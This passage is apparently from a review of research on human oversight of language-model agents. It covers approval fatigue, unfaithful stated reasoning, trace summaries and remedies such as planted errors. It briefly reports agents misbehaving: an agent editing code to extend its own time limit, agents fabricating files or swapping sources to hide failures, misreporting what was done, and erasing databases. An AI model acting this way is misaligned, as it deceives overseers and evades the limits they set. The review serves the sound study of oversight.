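The operators in the experiments so far supervised vehicles, ships and power plants. Many people now supervise agents that write software, browse the web and analyse data. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe such an agent as a large language model joined to an action layer. The model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, turns a goal stated in ordinary words into a plan, and the action layer carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The operator is usually the person who wanted the work done, and may be busy with something else while the agent runs.

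### More to check, and no fixed list

The students in Van der Kleij's study watched the same nine readings in every scenario, because designers can work out in advance what matters when a ship holds its position. With a language model agent, what matters depends on the task, and nobody may know until the agent is halfway through. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The answer depended on whether the family lived in Washington state, a detail no designer would have thought to put on a display. The agent assumed the family lived elsewhere, and only two participants noticed.

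Errors are also harder to define for agents built on language models than in the vehicle experiments, where each recommendation was either right or wrong. One participant, using an agent to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that it had returned five of the six and decided that five was probably good enough.

An agent can even change something the operator assumed was fixed. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. An operator who saw only the final results would have had no reason to suspect this.

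Systems with several agents can also give operators a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Using several agents also creates errors that can't be attributed to any one of them, as when one agent leaves out a fact that another needs and the other doesn't ask for it.

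### Stated reasons and real reasons

The SAT model drew on agents whose stored plans a display can read directly. A language model has no such store, and it writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that models' stated reasons may not reflect what drove their actions, which researchers call unfaithful reasoning. It also cites evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures by fabricating files or substituting one source for another.

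An unfaithful reason, one that isn't why the agent acted, is a different problem from a mistaken one. If a broken sensor reports fog that isn't there and the convoy agent changes the route because of it, an operator who checks the weather will find the mistake. But suppose a language model gives fog as its reason when it would have chosen the same route in clear weather, because the instructions happened to mention that route first. Checking the weather might confirm the fog and reassure the operator, who would still learn nothing about how the model chose the route.

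Transparency had its best results in Mercado's experiment, where the agent's reasons were always accurate. That accuracy is the hardest condition to guarantee with a language model, so this result may be the hardest to apply to agents built on one.

Records of what the agent did are more reliable evidence than its explanation of why, provided they come from the tools themselves. The agent can also be wrong about what it did. In Grunde-McLaughlin's study, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes believed the agent's statement that it had added three items to the cart, although the browser on the same screen showed two.

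### Finding errors in a finished run

The aquarium and pizza tasks came from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants ran three tasks at once. The agent showed a trace, a record of its steps and reasons, along with screenshots and a live view of the browser. Among the attempts that reached an answer, participants and agent together gave wrong answers in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked little beyond the final result.

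For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, which also listed the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged answers from finished runs. They could always open the full trace as well.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
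|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made this mistake especially easy, because it showed that the agent had visited the right page but not that it had misread the page. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Each percentage for wrong answers is also based on only about 23 judgements.

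The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw the ordinary trace for four answers. For the other four, the trace also included the checklist and assumptions, and participants could click on a requirement to see the evidence for it. The counts below are derived from the published averages.

| Measure | Trace alone | Trace with checklist |
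|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the checklist than without it. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting right answers more often, as in most of the Australian vehicle experiments. With so few participants, a real improvement could easily have gone undetected, and the time saved could also be due to chance.

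The rise in misplaced confidence is the more worrying result, although it is also imprecise. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's account, and a summary that relies entirely on that account can organise it but can't show where it is wrong. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

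These participants knew their job was to look for mistakes. Because they had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely, many redid parts of the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The last two studies also used finished runs, so they can't show whether a summary or an alert would help someone notice an error while the agent is still working.

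### Developers who seldom watch

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used coding agents every day. The developers supervised agents mainly by setting limits in advance, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the finished code. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and when developers did look, they scanned it quickly.

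Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because developers had already broken the work into small pieces. An agent finishes a small piece quickly, and its mistakes are contained, so there is little to gain from watching. Not watching is sensible here, and isn't complacency in the usual sense. But a developer who gives an agent a whole afternoon's work loses this protection, which depends on the pieces staying small.

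Developers had other signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, but by the time they noticed them, intervening was often useless. One developer said that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. These developers could reliably stop an agent but had little ability to redirect it.

Reviewing the code afterwards was hard for a reason similar to one Bainbridge described. One developer wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, and spent a long time working out where to make it because an agent had written the code. This was a small takeover, and it was slow because the developer had no mental picture of the program. Developers also had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts.

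They coped by taking shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. The plan is a particularly weak check, because an agent can depart from it. Developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked, while another was happy to let an agent work unchecked on a prototype.

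The interviews record what people say they do, so they can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees also worked at the same company as the researchers. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven preferred that an agent check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear only about something risky or unexpected. So some users want filtering by exception, but someone still has to define "risky" for an agent whose next task is unknown.

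### The fly that stood in for the group

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents perform routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's final numbers were close enough to pass.

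The researchers checked how the agent had produced the numbers and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer was nearly right and checking it could not have revealed the problem. An operator would have to check the method and know why scientists care about the differences between individual flies.

In another task, the agent had to work out when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. The plot works like an ecological display, and the check depends on how flies walk, which the agent's explanation can't change.

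Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot doesn't reveal this error, though, because the lines still alternate even when the labels are attached to the wrong frames.

Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of what monitoring should look like. The case shows a good cue, but because the team did not watch agents continuously, it does not show that anyone would notice the cue in time during a live run.

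The team also argued about how much to tell the agent beforehand, which Passi and Singh call steering. Short instructions left the agent to choose a method, which made its assumptions easier to see. Detailed instructions risked giving it the solution. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Outside a laboratory, an operator who writes down every step spends much of the effort that the agent was supposed to save.

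### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they act. Operators who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. A task like the vehicle task, where participants answered every recommendation, then becomes closer to passive monitoring, because operators click to approve without making a decision.

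Mitchell and colleagues present approval fatigue as one part of a larger argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". An operator needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work to supervise an agent well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of agents weakens all three, because the operator practises the work less and has fewer occasions to question anything. Their argument extends what Endsley and Kiris concluded about passive operators.

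They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's reactions. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This loop could not arise with the autopilots of Norman's day because they didn't learn from the crew.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It includes an observational study of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and personal accounts posted online. Writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent, and brain activity doesn't show how many errors someone would catch. A direct test would involve planting errors in agents' work and counting how many the same operators catch at the start and after six months. The paper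 reports no such measurement and presents the feedback loop only as a possibility.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight by people who can spot anomalies, resist automation bias, interpret outputs and intervene. This oversight therefore depends on abilities that Mitchell and colleagues think agents erode.

### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the job of keeping operators capable. Their proposals fall into six groups:

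| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Operators record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Measuring oversight | Supervisors plant known errors and see whether operators catch them |
| Training | Operators regularly do the work without the agent |
| Scheduling | Operators take breaks and rotate between tasks |
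| Role design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it |

Experiments on older automation support some of this. Rotation resembles the ten minutes of manual work that helped participants detect failures in an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. Planted errors also make failures less rare, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss. Rarity is a large part of why operators stop looking. However, operators might learn to catch only the kind of error that supervisors plant.

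Reducing the number of approvals should help too. In an invented example, an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator who spends ten seconds on each uses 33 minutes a day and sees a dangerous request about once a week. If rules approve the routine requests and leave ten, the operator can spend over three minutes on each in the same time, and one in 50 is dangerous. But this works only if the rules never approve a dangerous request, and as with older automation, the designers may not anticipate every failure.

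Mitchell and colleagues admit that measuring oversight means monitoring employees, and an employer could use the results in performance reviews. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

### Will people adapt, or tools improve?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. The developers who learned to give agents small tasks had already adapted to some extent.

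Another view is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and propose some improvements of this kind, but they object that explanations can be wrong, can increase undeserved trust in the agent, and do little for an operator too tired to read them. Grunde-McLaughlin's results support the point about trust.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on people's approval is a poor way to achieve it if those people have stopped paying attention.

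Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective oversight is currently infeasible, partly because of the gap between the goal an operator states, the plan the agent makes and the actions it takes, and partly because the agent's work is hard to observe and judging it depends on the setting. Passi also claims that the transparency of current agents is incompatible with effective oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* develops this complaint, arguing that builders display whatever the software can easily produce, such as a scrolling log, when they should start from what an operator has to notice in time to act.

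"Incompatible" seems too strong. The biologists found the substituted fly by going through the agent's work, and participants with an ordinary trace caught about half of the wrong answers. But the biologists were testing the agent and had time to investigate, which most operators don't have. The weaker claim, that a raw log is a bad display for supervision, is well supported. Passi co-wrote the interview study, the fieldwork report and the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so their agreement should count for less than four independent conclusions.

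### How many agents, and how much time

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* concludes that having a person in the loop counts as oversight only if that person has an accurate idea of what the system is doing, a manageable number of things to supervise and time to act. In the research it reviews, people supervise less well when watching several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. The time available to intervene is consistently among the best predictors of a successful takeover, and often matters more than experience.

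Agents make both conditions harder to meet. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system continually reassigns tasks as the status of military units changes. The system's speed determines how many changes need review, regardless of how many officers are available. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, an officer can keep up with two changes a minute. In a crisis, when a mistake would matter most, there may be six a minute, which leaves ten seconds for each.

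The scenario also shows why a high approval rate is hard to interpret, since it rises both when the system improves and when officers stop reading. The paper recommends recording how often officers reject a recommendation, and why. In another scenario, three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound by itself, but together they make conflicting assumptions about where forces will be and when. An officer assigned to check only one plan would find nothing wrong.

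The paper's account of supervision is a literature review, and it leaves how to test supervision for later work. Much of its evidence comes from vehicles, robots and remote operation. The account therefore assumes that those findings apply to language model agents, and can't serve as evidence that they do.

### Which results carry over

The best argument that the findings apply to agents built on language models is that the operators are still human. People have no more attention for a scrolling log than for a wall of gauges, and a plausible explanation reassures them as much from a coding agent as from a convoy agent. The few studies of language model agents are consistent with this argument. Developers lost track of code they hadn't written, and a clearer display made participants more confident without helping them catch more errors.

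The findings about how operators fail probably transfer to agents built on language models better than the findings about which displays help operators. A display of reasons helps when the reasons are accurate, and a filter helps when its designers know what matters. Neither condition is safe to assume for an agent that writes its own explanations and takes on new kinds of task.

Unlike someone supervising a ship or aircraft, the operator of a software agent can often stop it, restore the old files and try again, so a slow takeover does much less harm. Results about reaction time matter most for actions that can't be undone. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a coding agent that erased databases, and a payment may be just as hard to reverse. Builders could have agents ask for approval only before such actions.

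Marking changes may be the display feature most likely to transfer to agents built on language models. The arrows in van der Kleij's experiment helped students recover after an interruption, and programmers already have something similar in the diff, a view that highlights every line that differs between two versions of a file. A diff comes from comparing the files, so an agent's unfaithful explanation can't distort it. But it can be thousands of lines long, and it records only changes to files. The agent that substituted one fly for the whole group would have left an accurate diff, but only someone who knew the method would have spotted the error.
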